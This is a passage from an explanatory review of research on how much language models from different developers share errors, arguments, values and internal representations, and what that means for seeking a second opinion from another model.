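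Unanimous answers to medical questions are also less reliable when the questions are harder. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedMCQA, another exam benchmark, 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is expert-level, the candidates agreed on only 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Eight candidate answers may have more in common than advisers from eight developers, so these rates don't directly apply to a second opinion from another company's model. But they show that unanimous answers can be mostly wrong on questions beyond the models' knowledge.

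The study tested whether differences in meaning among the written explanations could help separate right unanimous answers from wrong ones. They helped somewhat, scoring 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the question again and checking whether the consensus held worked better, scoring 0.638 to 0.729. Neither method is accurate enough for a patient to use to decide which unanimous answers to trust.

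### More advisers and majority votes

Consulting more advisers helps less than their number suggests. Suppose that *n* advisers estimate how many charging stations a city has, and that a user averages their estimates. If each estimate has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

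*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With five advisers and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or about 1.7. If one adviser's estimate is typically off by 100 stations, the average of five independent estimates would be off by about 45, but with this correlation it is off by about 77. Adding more advisers doesn't help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

The formula applies to averages of estimates with equal variances and equal correlations. It also leaves out any error that is the same for every adviser. If all the advisers rely on an old count that is 200 stations too low, their average will be 200 too low, no matter how many advisers there are.

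The number of independent advisers is only a rough guide for votes. In the two-model example, the correlation between the models' errors is 0.375, so they count as 1.45 independent advisers. Like error consistency, that number does not depend on which wrong answers the models give. If they never gave the same wrong answer, every answer they agreed on would be right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models that judge other models' output. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of the errors on these items came from calling something a contradiction when it wasn't. If models that extract attack graphs share this tendency, two of them could draw the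 same false arrow, and a researcher might take their agreement as confirmation.

Mixing different kinds of judges helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At a correlation of 0.34, a panel with one judge per family would be worth at most about three independent judges (1/0.34), however many families it included. The 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every one of its members.

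A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority was wrong even though some model had the right answer. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

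Whether majority voting helps depends on what the user would do otherwise, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy of all 15, which was 74.6%, so it would have helped someone who picked a model at random. Someone who already knew which four models were strongest would have done better using any of them.

Medical results are similar. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models was right on 88.0% of 3,076 medical questions, and the best single model was right on 88.3%. The difference is well within chance (*p* = 0.47). The study attributes the lack of improvement to weaker models outvoting stronger ones. The best committee had four models and reached 89.4%, but finding it required the results of every possible committee, which a user would not have. That committee also cost 3.1 times as much as the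 best single model, and polling all twelve cost 10.2 times as much.

The same study suggests consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This would save money but miss some of the most important errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, with GPT-4.1 repeating its answer about 85% of the time and the Claude models about 78%. A user who followed the rule would often not have consulted a second model on these questions, and would have received the same wrong answer if they had.

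People can also be judged by correlated models they didn't choose. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but the rest couldn't escape one model's mistake by applying to another firm. Even so, the firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they used each AI company's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection, so greater accuracy can be worth some loss of independence.

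### Asking one model to check another

A user may ask one model to check another's answer. If the second model has the same fact wrong, it will approve the error. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key and grading other models against them. Each model used as the key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

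Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The study covered 39 models in all. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. The higher marks were partly deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate too. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

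Models can teach each other more when their knowledge differs. Goel and colleagues trained three larger models on labels from four smaller ones, across 15 language tasks. The smaller models had already specialised in each task and started about 4 percentage points more accurate than the larger ones. Training on their labels raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than that of the smaller models. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models had been less alike before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

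To find out where the gains came from, the researchers also trained the larger models on the correct labels. On test questions that these versions still got wrong but the smaller teacher got right, the students that had learned from the teacher were correct 42.2% of the time, which suggests that they had gained knowledge they lacked from the teacher. The experiment didn't deliberately vary how similar the models in each pair were, so it can't establish that the difference between them caused the larger gains. It also concerns training, and a user who reads two answers may not be able to tell which adviser has the missing fact.

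### Tempting options and flawed questions

Tempting wrong options, hard questions or errors in the answer key may explain some of the measured similarity. Some studies control for these problems much more than others.

| Study | Tempting options | Hard questions | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | no control | no control | no control |
| Goel and colleagues | no control | similarity only slightly higher on harder questions | no control |
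| Tieman and Markou | baseline from the other 36 models' wrong answers | only through each model's overall error rate | partly, through the same baseline |
| Ding | only for preferred letters | no control | notes that some items appear mislabelled |
| Manrique and colleagues | no baseline | no control | looked for causes in the ten hardest questions |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth, and that some questions are harder than others. Their 60% is therefore good evidence that models often give the same answer when they are wrong, but weak evidence that they learned the mistake from a common source. Tieman and Markou have the best control for tempting options, and it also accounts for some errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong and every model gives the correct answer, the other models' matching "errors" raise the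 expected agreement along with the observed agreement.

Models' preferences for certain answer letters can also affect how often they agree. Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Its main answer kept the same content across the orderings on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. The models chose option D too rarely regardless of its content, so two advisers could agree because both avoid D. The expected rates in Ding's comparison with the Claude models account for letter preferences, but not for options with tempting content.

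Of these problems, only errors in the answer key make agreement look less valuable to a user than it is. If two of the six shared wrong answers in the two-model example were actually right, agreed answers would be right 95% of the time (72 of 76) instead of 92%. Ding's results may include such errors. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were marked wrong on the same six of the 46 questions, and on one of these every model answered D although the key lists B.

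The Colombian test also has flawed items. All 15 models missed five questions. One of these needed a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and another concerned a disputed legal doctrine. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The five questions that every model missed can't explain why the vote did worse than Gemini, because both got them wrong. Without them, the vote would score 85.7% and Gemini 92.0%.

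*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher would expect from independent models. That expectation depends on which models and questions are in the study, however the researcher measures question difficulty. Suppose three models all believe that a city has 50 charging stations when it has 500. If they are the only models in the study, the question looks hard, and a correction for difficulty removes their shared error. If a dozen other models answer it correctly, the same error looks like something the three have in common.

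The objection matters less to someone seeking a second opinion, because the uncorrected figures are the relevant ones for them. The best test set for that person would have questions like their own and a carefully checked answer key.

### From answers to premises

Matching answers on a multiple-choice test are only indirect evidence about the premises two advisers would argue from. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong may pick the same one by chance. In written answers, one adviser may overstate the number of charging stations while another misreads the law on emissions, so their mistakes may match less often than on a test.

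A model that can choose the right answer may still argue from false premises. In Manrique and colleagues' study, the best model chose the right option on over 90% of the closed questions, but the models' written answers to other legal questions scored at most 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. These are different scales, so the gap doesn't measure a loss of accuracy. But a further check found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provisions or didn't exist.

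Several chains of reasoning can share a false premise and still reach the right answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines the steps of several written chains into one graph. In one medical case, the graph's final answer was correct: gastroschisis, a defect in a newborn's abdominal wall. But six of the chains had called the defect an omphalocele, a different condition, and a multiple-choice test would not have shown that error.

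Disagreement about the answer can be just as misleading. In a tax case from the same study, chains of reasoning reached different answers although they started from the same statute and the same two facts about the family. In some, the inference was that Bob was Alice's uncle, and in others that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother. Those statements describe the same relationship, but the first group treated Alice as the taxpayer.

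## How often models give the same arguments and advice

Multiple-choice answers don't include reasons, so researchers have to let models write to find out whether two advisers would give the same reasons. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by five models with essays by people on the same contested questions.

The human essays came from two publications. Until 2018, the *New York Times* ran a series called Room for Debate, in which several guest writers each answered one question in about 350 words. The study used 1,039 of their answers to 195 questions, and 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They wrote 23,381 essays, without web access, in three settings:

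- *Vanilla*: the model saw only the question and wrote one essay. The researchers repeated this several times and picked out the model's most representative main argument.
- *Diversified*: the model wrote a set of essays in one response, with instructions to vary the positions and supporting arguments as much as possible.
- *Position-guided*: the model also received one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote as that person.

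### Matching the arguments

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, extracted one main argument from each essay and its supporting sub-arguments, usually four or five. It then compared arguments from the same debate two at a time and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs counted as matches. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and Gemini agreed with each of them on whether a pair matched 93% of the time. The researchers did not report a similar check for sub-arguments.

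Arguments that overlap strongly can still disagree. In one such pair, both arguments favour eating lower-impact fish, but one relies on transparency and regulation to change the market, while the other calls eco-labels flawed. Two advisers who differed this way might disagree about whether a shopper can trust the label on a tin of tuna.

The study's main measure is the *unique rate*, the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in that group. Larger groups offer more chances to match, so the study compares samples of equal size. If a group has *n* arguments and one of them matches *d* others, the chance that it has no match in a random sample of *m* arguments that includes it is

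C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The unique rate is the average of this chance over the whole group. For example, if nine people answer a question and one person's argument matches two others, it would be unique in 15/70, or 21%, of samples of five.

### Main arguments

| Unique rate | People | Models, vanilla |
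|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |
| Sub-arguments, *New York Times*, equivalent pairs only | 94.9% | 60.6% |
| Sub-arguments, *Boston Review*, equivalent pairs only | 89.8% | 56.8% |

When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously trying to keep everything sterile. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how hygiene standards differ between cultures.

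The unique rate is the share of arguments that match no other model's, so a rate of 3.4% doesn't mean that two models agree 97% of the time. If three of the five models support a diesel ban with one shared argument and the other two oppose it with another, the unique rate is zero, but only four of the ten possible pairs of models agree.

The comparison also favours the human writers in two ways. It counts every human essay but only each model's most representative argument, which leaves out any unusual essay by Claude. The people were also not a random sample. Editors who invite several writers to debate a question have good reason to choose people who will say different things, so their choices may account for some of the gap.

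Prompting for diversity helped, but unevenly. The share of unique main arguments within each model's set of diversified essays ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. But a typical model produced only 50 to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one. Surprisingly, no model's main argument was that astrology appeals to people because the brain tends to look for patterns, an explanation that two of five human writers gave.

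### Supporting arguments

Two essays can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so the study also compared sub-arguments among essays with the same main argument. In 16 *New York Times* debates, at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. Among the essays that made it, 9.1% of the models' sub-arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's. Diversified prompting raised the models' rate to 22.9%. These debates are unlikely to be typical, because the researchers selected them for agreement on the main argument.

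Models from different developers gave heavily overlapping reasons. The share of a model's sub-arguments that matched at least one from the other four models ranged from 91% for MiniMax to 98% for Gemini. When only equivalent pairs are counted, the share ranged from 36% to 62%. Someone who had already consulted four of the models would therefore find most of the fifth's reasons in these debates roughly familiar, though often not identical.

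In the position-guided essays, changing the prompt seemed to vary the arguments more than changing the model did. Only 6.8% of sub-arguments were unique when five models wrote as the same person, compared with an average of 18.4% when one model wrote as different people. A user who wants different reasons may do better asking the same adviser to argue from another person's point of view than paying for a second adviser.

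### Facts or generalities

Matching statements from two advisers are direct evidence of a shared factual basis only when they make the same factual claim, such as that a city has too few charging stations. If both advisers say that the city should balance clean air against the cost to residents, they haven't committed to any particular fact about the city.

*Argument Collapse* reports that people more often cited specific cases and concrete measures, while the models repeated broad concepts and hedged statements. This description comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which compared sets of sub-arguments with their authorship hidden. General statements are also easier to match, because they contain fewer details that could differ.

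The models' published examples include both factual claims and recommendations. Claude wrote that sex offenders reoffend less than other felons, which researchers can check. MiniMax made a broad factual claim, that the damage from a data breach spreads far beyond the company responsible. Gemini's example, that a global framework must guarantee medical care for surrogate mothers, is mainly a recommendation. The study doesn't count how many repeated sub-arguments are of each kind, so we can't tell from the 9.1% figure how many factual premises the models share.

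Essays on opposite sides give better evidence. In 26 yes-or-no debates, the researchers took one diversified essay from each model strongly in favour and one strongly against. About 12.7% of the sub-arguments in an opposing pair matched, compared with 6.5% for people. In a debate about applying Western child labour standards in developing countries, an essay on each side warned that prohibition can push children into more dangerous informal work. The supporter concluded that governments should also pay for schooling and help families, while the opponent concluded that rich countries should not impose their rules. Two advisers working from the same facts might disagree in a similar way.

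The researchers also had Gemini sort the 437 matches between opposing model essays by type.

| Type of shared sub-argument | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of a cause | 33% | 45% |
| Functionalist assessment | 19% | 13% |
| Normative principle | 18% | 18% |
| Definition or boundary of a category | 17% | 5% |
| Proposal for reform | 13% | 18% |

Claims about causes are factual, and many assessments of how something functions probably are too. Together, these two types make up about half of the matches. The other half are mostly principles, definitions and proposals, which two systems can agree on without accepting the same facts. The human column is based on only 60 matches, so the differences between the columns are uncertain.

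The 12.7% figure is also an imperfect measure of shared facts. A fifth of the opposing pairs came from a single model, so they don't measure agreement between developers. With equivalent pairs only, the rates fell to 0.7% for models and 0.5% for people, too close to distinguish. On the other hand, an essay in favour of a diesel ban would probably leave out the shortage of charging stations because it weakens the case, even if the model that wrote the essay would not dispute it. The two sides could therefore share many more premises than their essays show.

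### Values in AI debates

If models accept much the same facts, their disagreements might come from values. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, measured the values that models appeal to in debates. They had five systems debate each of 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates. One system, R-Debater, is built for debating, and the other four are the general-purpose models Claude 3.6 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus. They compared each of these debates with one human debate on the same topic.

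The method has three steps.

1. A language model copies out the passages in each speech that serve as premises, and pairs each with the claim that the speaker's side is defending. It agreed with human annotators on 86% of judgments (kappa 0.71).
2. Another model-based tool scores each pair from 0 to 1 on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition, achievement and universalism. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. The tool found 91% of the values that people had assigned, but 26% of the values it assigned were ones that people had not.
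3. Averages of these scores give a value profile for each speech, each side and the whole debate.

Li and colleagues measure how widely a profile spreads over the ten values by its entropy, −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*), where *P*(*v*) is the share of value *v*. Human speeches averaged 1.25 and the systems' speeches 1.47 to 1.55. With natural logarithms, these figures are equivalent to about 3.5 equally weighted values per speech for people and 4.3 to 4.7 for the systems. The difference remained after adjustment for length, vocabulary and repetition. It was much smaller over whole debates (1.65 for people and 1.71 to 1.76 for the systems), so people covered nearly as wide a range of values but concentrated on fewer in each speech.

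In their speech on whether love is a necessity, for example, the human debaters kept returning to dignity and care, while R-Debater moved between care, pleasure, achievement, security and freedom. A panel of 120 experienced debaters, who didn't know which debates were human, also rated the human debates highest for keeping to a focused set of values.

The study cannot show whether models differ more in values than in premises, because it compares each system with people but doesn't match one system's premises with another's. The value profiles don't show this either. Each system shared about two of its three leading values with the human debate on the same topic, but two systems that each share two with that debate could have anywhere from one to three in common. The systems did not differ significantly in how widely they spread their values, but two profiles can be equally spread over different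 values.

A more serious problem is that the value labels depend on the premises. A debater who says that diesel fumes cause asthma may get a high score for security, because Schwartz's definition of security includes health. If another debater leaves out asthma because it doubts the evidence, a factual difference will look like a difference in values. The debaters also argued assigned sides, so their speeches don't show which value a system would put first as an adviser. A study could answer the question by matching the premises of several models arguing the same side, then asking each model separately to accept or reject every premise and rank the values.

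### Advice

Many Room for Debate questions ask what a government or business should do, so an essay's main argument is often a recommendation. The models sometimes made the same one. For example, all five proposed phasing out federal money for rebuilding coastal homes so that private owners bear the risk of the location. None of the five human writers suggested this.

But this example comes from the diversified essays, in which a model may recommend several incompatible things. On overcrowded national parks, all five models argued for restricting access and also for avoiding broad restrictions. On research funded by companies, all five argued that governments should sharply reduce it and also that they need not. The models have the same arguments available, but the essays don't show which one each model would give to a person who asked only once.

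The vanilla essays are closer to ordinary advice. On yes-or-no questions, 56.1% supported the proposal and 34.5% opposed it, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% of human essays. These figures combine all the models, so they don't show how often two models took the same side on the same question. The models also took a strong position less often than people did, in 63.4% of essays compared with 76.1%.

When advisers hedge, they can seem to agree while giving the user little advice. When asked what the country gains and loses as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models said its influence improves government services but threatens democratic accountability or regulation. These answers may not help an official decide whether to hire a software company.

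These essays are too general to show whether models give the same advice on personal and medical decisions. All five models argued that a vegan diet may not suit everyone, because of health conditions and possible deficiencies. That doesn't show whether they would all advise the same anaemic patient against it, or whether they would give the same reason, such as her iron levels, her other illnesses or the cost of supplements. The medical tests of model committees don't show this either, because they compared answers with an answer key. The essays and debates also don't test whether models agree on what a particular person should do in a moral dilemma.

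Researchers could test this directly by giving several advisers the same detailed case and asking each for a recommendation and its reasons. They could then remove one fact at a time, such as the emphysema in the blood-pressure case, and see which advisers change their recommendation.

### Similarity in open-ended answers

Models also converge in writing that isn't argumentative. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used some identical phrases when describing an iPhone case. Answers from the same model were not much more similar, with an average above 0.8 for 79% of combinations of model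 and request.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers, usually to different requests, score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they note that this is not a matched baseline. For a fairer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Some pairs of models in the original study therefore gave answers that were hardly more similar than answers with different ideas.

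Some of the effect remains. Between 20 and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of the original experiments. That experiment compared answers from the same model, so it is weaker evidence about models from different developers.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90.2% compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so a human group might favour it too, but neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

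### Why the arguments converge

Models may give the same arguments because those arguments are good. In Room for Debate, 77% of the models' vanilla main arguments matched at least one human argument. A language model that scored essays on 15 aspects of argument quality rated common arguments above unique ones in 62% of debates for human essays and 64% for the models' diversified essays. But that scoring model may give higher scores to familiar arguments. Stronger evidence would come from experts who answer independently and aren't selected by editors for variety. If they converged on the same arguments as the models, and readers who didn't know the source found those arguments better supported, quality would be a good explanation for the overlap.

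Models may give the same arguments because they were trained on the same text. *Argument Collapse* checked whether the models might have memorised the debates by looking at the six most recent *Boston Review* forums. People's main arguments were still unique more often than the models' (84.0% versus 35.6%). All six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but only one clearly appeared after GPT's ended, and only one after Claude's. DeepSeek and MiniMax don't disclose their dates. Copying from the forums is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could have been trained on similar arguments from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models give similar answers because they share training data or were trained on text written by other models, but they didn't test either explanation.

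Shared mistakes would help researchers tell these explanations apart. If two advisers give the same wrong count of charging stations, the quality of the argument can't explain the match. Researchers could also give both advisers the correct count. An adviser that follows the best argument should then drop the objection that there are too few stations, while one that repeats a familiar argument may keep it.

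The measurement method explains some of the similarity, but probably not the gap between models and people. Counting only equivalent sub-arguments raises the models' unique rate in the *New York Times* debates from 9.1% to 60.6%, but it also raises the human rate, so the gap stays at 32 to 34 percentage points. The gap also persists in the longer *Boston Review* essays.

Prompts also affect how much answers vary. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. In the position-guided essays, more detailed prompts made each model's arguments vary more between assigned writers, but they didn't make the five models less alike when writing as the same person. These prompts supplied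 the main argument, which would itself make the models' essays more similar. A better test would give the advisers all the details of a case but leave the conclusion to them. If short prompts cause the similarity, the advisers' reasons should differ more in this test than when each sees only a one-line question.

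## How training and internal representations affect the common ground

A language model picks up most of its facts by learning to predict text. If thousands of web pages list 50 charging stations in a city, a model that predicts those pages well will give "50" a high probability, whichever company built it. Two advisers can therefore share a fact or a mistake even if their developers have never been in contact. They can also have different facts if their training texts, later training or live sources differ.

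### What makes models' facts converge

Many developers train on the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web. To test whether such overlap makes models more alike, they trained pairs of small models and controlled the proportion of training examples each pair shared, keeping it the same in every category of data. The models included image classifiers and small language models trained on Shakespeare or simple short stories. In nearly all of them, pairs that shared more examples had more similar *representations*, the patterns of internal activity by which models encode inputs.

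The researchers set the overlap themselves, so this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. But they measured how models encode inputs, not whether the models accept the same facts. A direct test would be to plant one invented fact in text that both models read and another in text that only one reads, then ask both models about both facts.

Two models' training data can overlap in content beyond the pages they share. If two newspapers copied the wrong count of charging stations from the same press release, two models that each learned from a different one of those newspapers will both have the wrong count.

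Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. A teacher model answers questions and a student model learns to reproduce the answers, so the teacher's mistakes enter the student's training as if they were correct. The experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which larger models learned from smaller specialised ones, is evidence that correct answers spread this way. To test whether mistakes also spread, researchers could train one student on the teacher's answers and another on the same answers with the mistakes corrected. If only the first student repeats those mistakes, the teacher's text is the cause.

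*Post-training* is the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Two models with similar post-training may assert, qualify or refuse to make the same claims. The closest evidence from Li and colleagues is an experiment that varied the task and kept the data fixed. Both models in a pair saw the same images, which combined shapes, digits and colours. At the lowest level of overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other to name the digit. At the highest level, both learned to name all three features. Across their experiments, models trained on more similar tasks generally had more similar representations, and the effect was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped. Naming shapes is very different from giving advice, so this is only weak evidence about post-training.

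Two advisers may also be versions of the same base model. A company that adapts an open model inherits what the model has learned, including its mistakes, and changes only some of it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture shared more wrong answers, but that evidence is correlational, and models can share an architecture without sharing any training. The compression distance from Tieman and Markou can't identify the cause either, because a model's prompt and how it selects words may also affect it. A cleaner experiment would adapt two copies of one base model to different data, adapt two different base models to the same data, and compare how many mistakes each pair shares.

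### What makes models' facts diverge

Advisers can also lose common ground. In experiments by Li and colleagues, models with less data or fewer tasks in common had less similar representations.

Two advisers may rely on different facts because their training text ends on different dates. Suppose a city with 50 charging stations opens 450 more in March. An adviser whose training text ends in January will say that the city has 50, while one whose text ends in June may say 500. The second adviser may still say 50, because its training text includes years of pages with the old number and only a few months of pages with the new one. Comparing an older model with a newer one doesn't isolate the effect of the date, because the newer model usually differs in size and post-training too. Researchers can better isolate it by asking both models about facts that changed between the two dates and similar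 facts that did not. If the models disagree much more about the facts that changed, the dates are the likely cause.

The effects of language and country are hard to separate. Texts in different languages can give different accounts of the same war, border or election, and governments may restrict which account a model gives. Asking one model the same question in two languages isolates the effect of the question's language. If models from two countries answer the same question differently in the same language, that shows only a correlation with country, because the difference could come from the training text, the post-training or the law. The cause matters when we compare premises, because a model that avoids a topic for legal reasons may have learned the same facts as a model that discusses it freely.

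Specialist fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow body of text, can add facts that other models lack and weaken a model's recall of facts it learned earlier. For example, an adviser fine-tuned on one hospital's guidelines may recommend that hospital's dose of a drug. Researchers who have the model from before the fine-tuning can easily isolate this effect by asking both versions the same questions.

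Models are likely to differ on rare facts even when their training data is similar. Suppose two developers' datasets each have a 50% chance of including any given web page, independently of the other. A fact that appears on only one page has a 25% chance of being in both datasets and a 50% chance of being in exactly one. A fact that appears on ten pages has a 99.8% chance of being in both. Real datasets aren't independent samples, and a model may not retain a fact that appears only once in its training data. But the calculation shows why two models' agreement about the capital of France is poor evidence that they will agree about charging stations in a small town. Researchers could test this by planting invented facts on different numbers of pages.

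Many advisers search the web before they answer, so their facts depend partly on which pages they find. Search can make two similar models disagree, or give two very different models the same outdated figure. If two advisers disagree about the number of charging stations, for example, researchers can isolate the effect of search by having each answer again from the other's pages.

| | First adviser's pages | Second adviser's pages |
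|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 50 | 500 |
| Second adviser | 50 | 500 |

Here the answer depends entirely on the pages. If each adviser had kept its original figure after the swap, the difference would come from the models. Counting the web addresses two systems share is less informative than swapping pages, because different pages can repeat the same source, and two systems can take different figures from the same page.

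### How researchers compare representations

A representation is a list of numbers. Researchers can't compare two models' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and the first number in one has no particular connection with the first number in the other. Instead, they give both models the same items and compare how the items relate to one another in each model.

In a simple hypothetical case, two tiny models encode each claim with two numbers. The first depends on the topic and the second on whether the claim is true.

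| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines train the immune system | (5, 1) | (1, 5) |
| Vaccines mend broken bones | (5, −1) | (1, −5) |
| Diesel engines burn fuel | (−5, 1) | (−1, 5) |
| Diesel engines run on water | (−5, −1) | (−1, −5) |

If each model classifies a claim as true when its second number is positive, both classify all four claims correctly. Yet three common similarity measures give very different results for the two models.

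*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's *k* closest items that the two models have in common, averaged over all items. The claim closest to "vaccines train the immune system" is the other claim about vaccines in model A, but the other true claim in model B. Every claim has a different nearest neighbour in each model, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 0. The score does not reflect how far away the neighbours are or anything beyond the nearest *k*.

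*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all pairs of items. For each model, researchers subtract the average representation and then calculate a similarity *K*(*i*, *j*) for every pair of items by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. They then compare the two sets of similarities:

CKA = Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*_B(*i*, *j*)²).

Two claims with the same topic but different truth values have a similarity of 25 − 1 = 24 in model A and 1 − 25 = −24 in model B. Over all pairs, CKA is (26² − 24² − 24² + 26²)/(26² + 24² + 24² + 26²) = 0.08. The largest differences between items dominate the score, and in model A these are differences in topic, so CKA gives little weight to the number that determines the answers.

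A *learned mapping* is a rule that converts one model's numbers into the other's. Researchers fit the rule on some items and test it on others. In the example, dividing model A's first number by five and multiplying its second by five gives model B's numbers exactly, so the two models get a perfect score. A good mapping shows that one model's representation contains the information in the other's, but not that both models use that information. A very flexible rule can also compute answers that neither representation makes explicit.

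### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks become more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They proposed that the networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", which they compared to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind what we perceive.

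The best-known experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models encoded the images, and language models encoded the captions. The researchers then compared each image's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, although the language models had learned only from text.

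The theoretical argument is that photographs and text both record events in the same world. If charging stations often occur near car parks, they will appear together in photographs and in captions, so a model could learn the connection from either. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies a strong assumption behind this argument, which is that each kind of data corresponds one-to-one with the underlying events. Real data doesn't meet this assumption, because a photograph of a charging station doesn't show who paid for it, and a caption that gives the price may not mention that the station is broken.

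Even if AI advisers and debaters fully converged on one statistical model, they could still hold false beliefs, because a model of the text people write also has to predict their misconceptions.

### Do the representations really converge?

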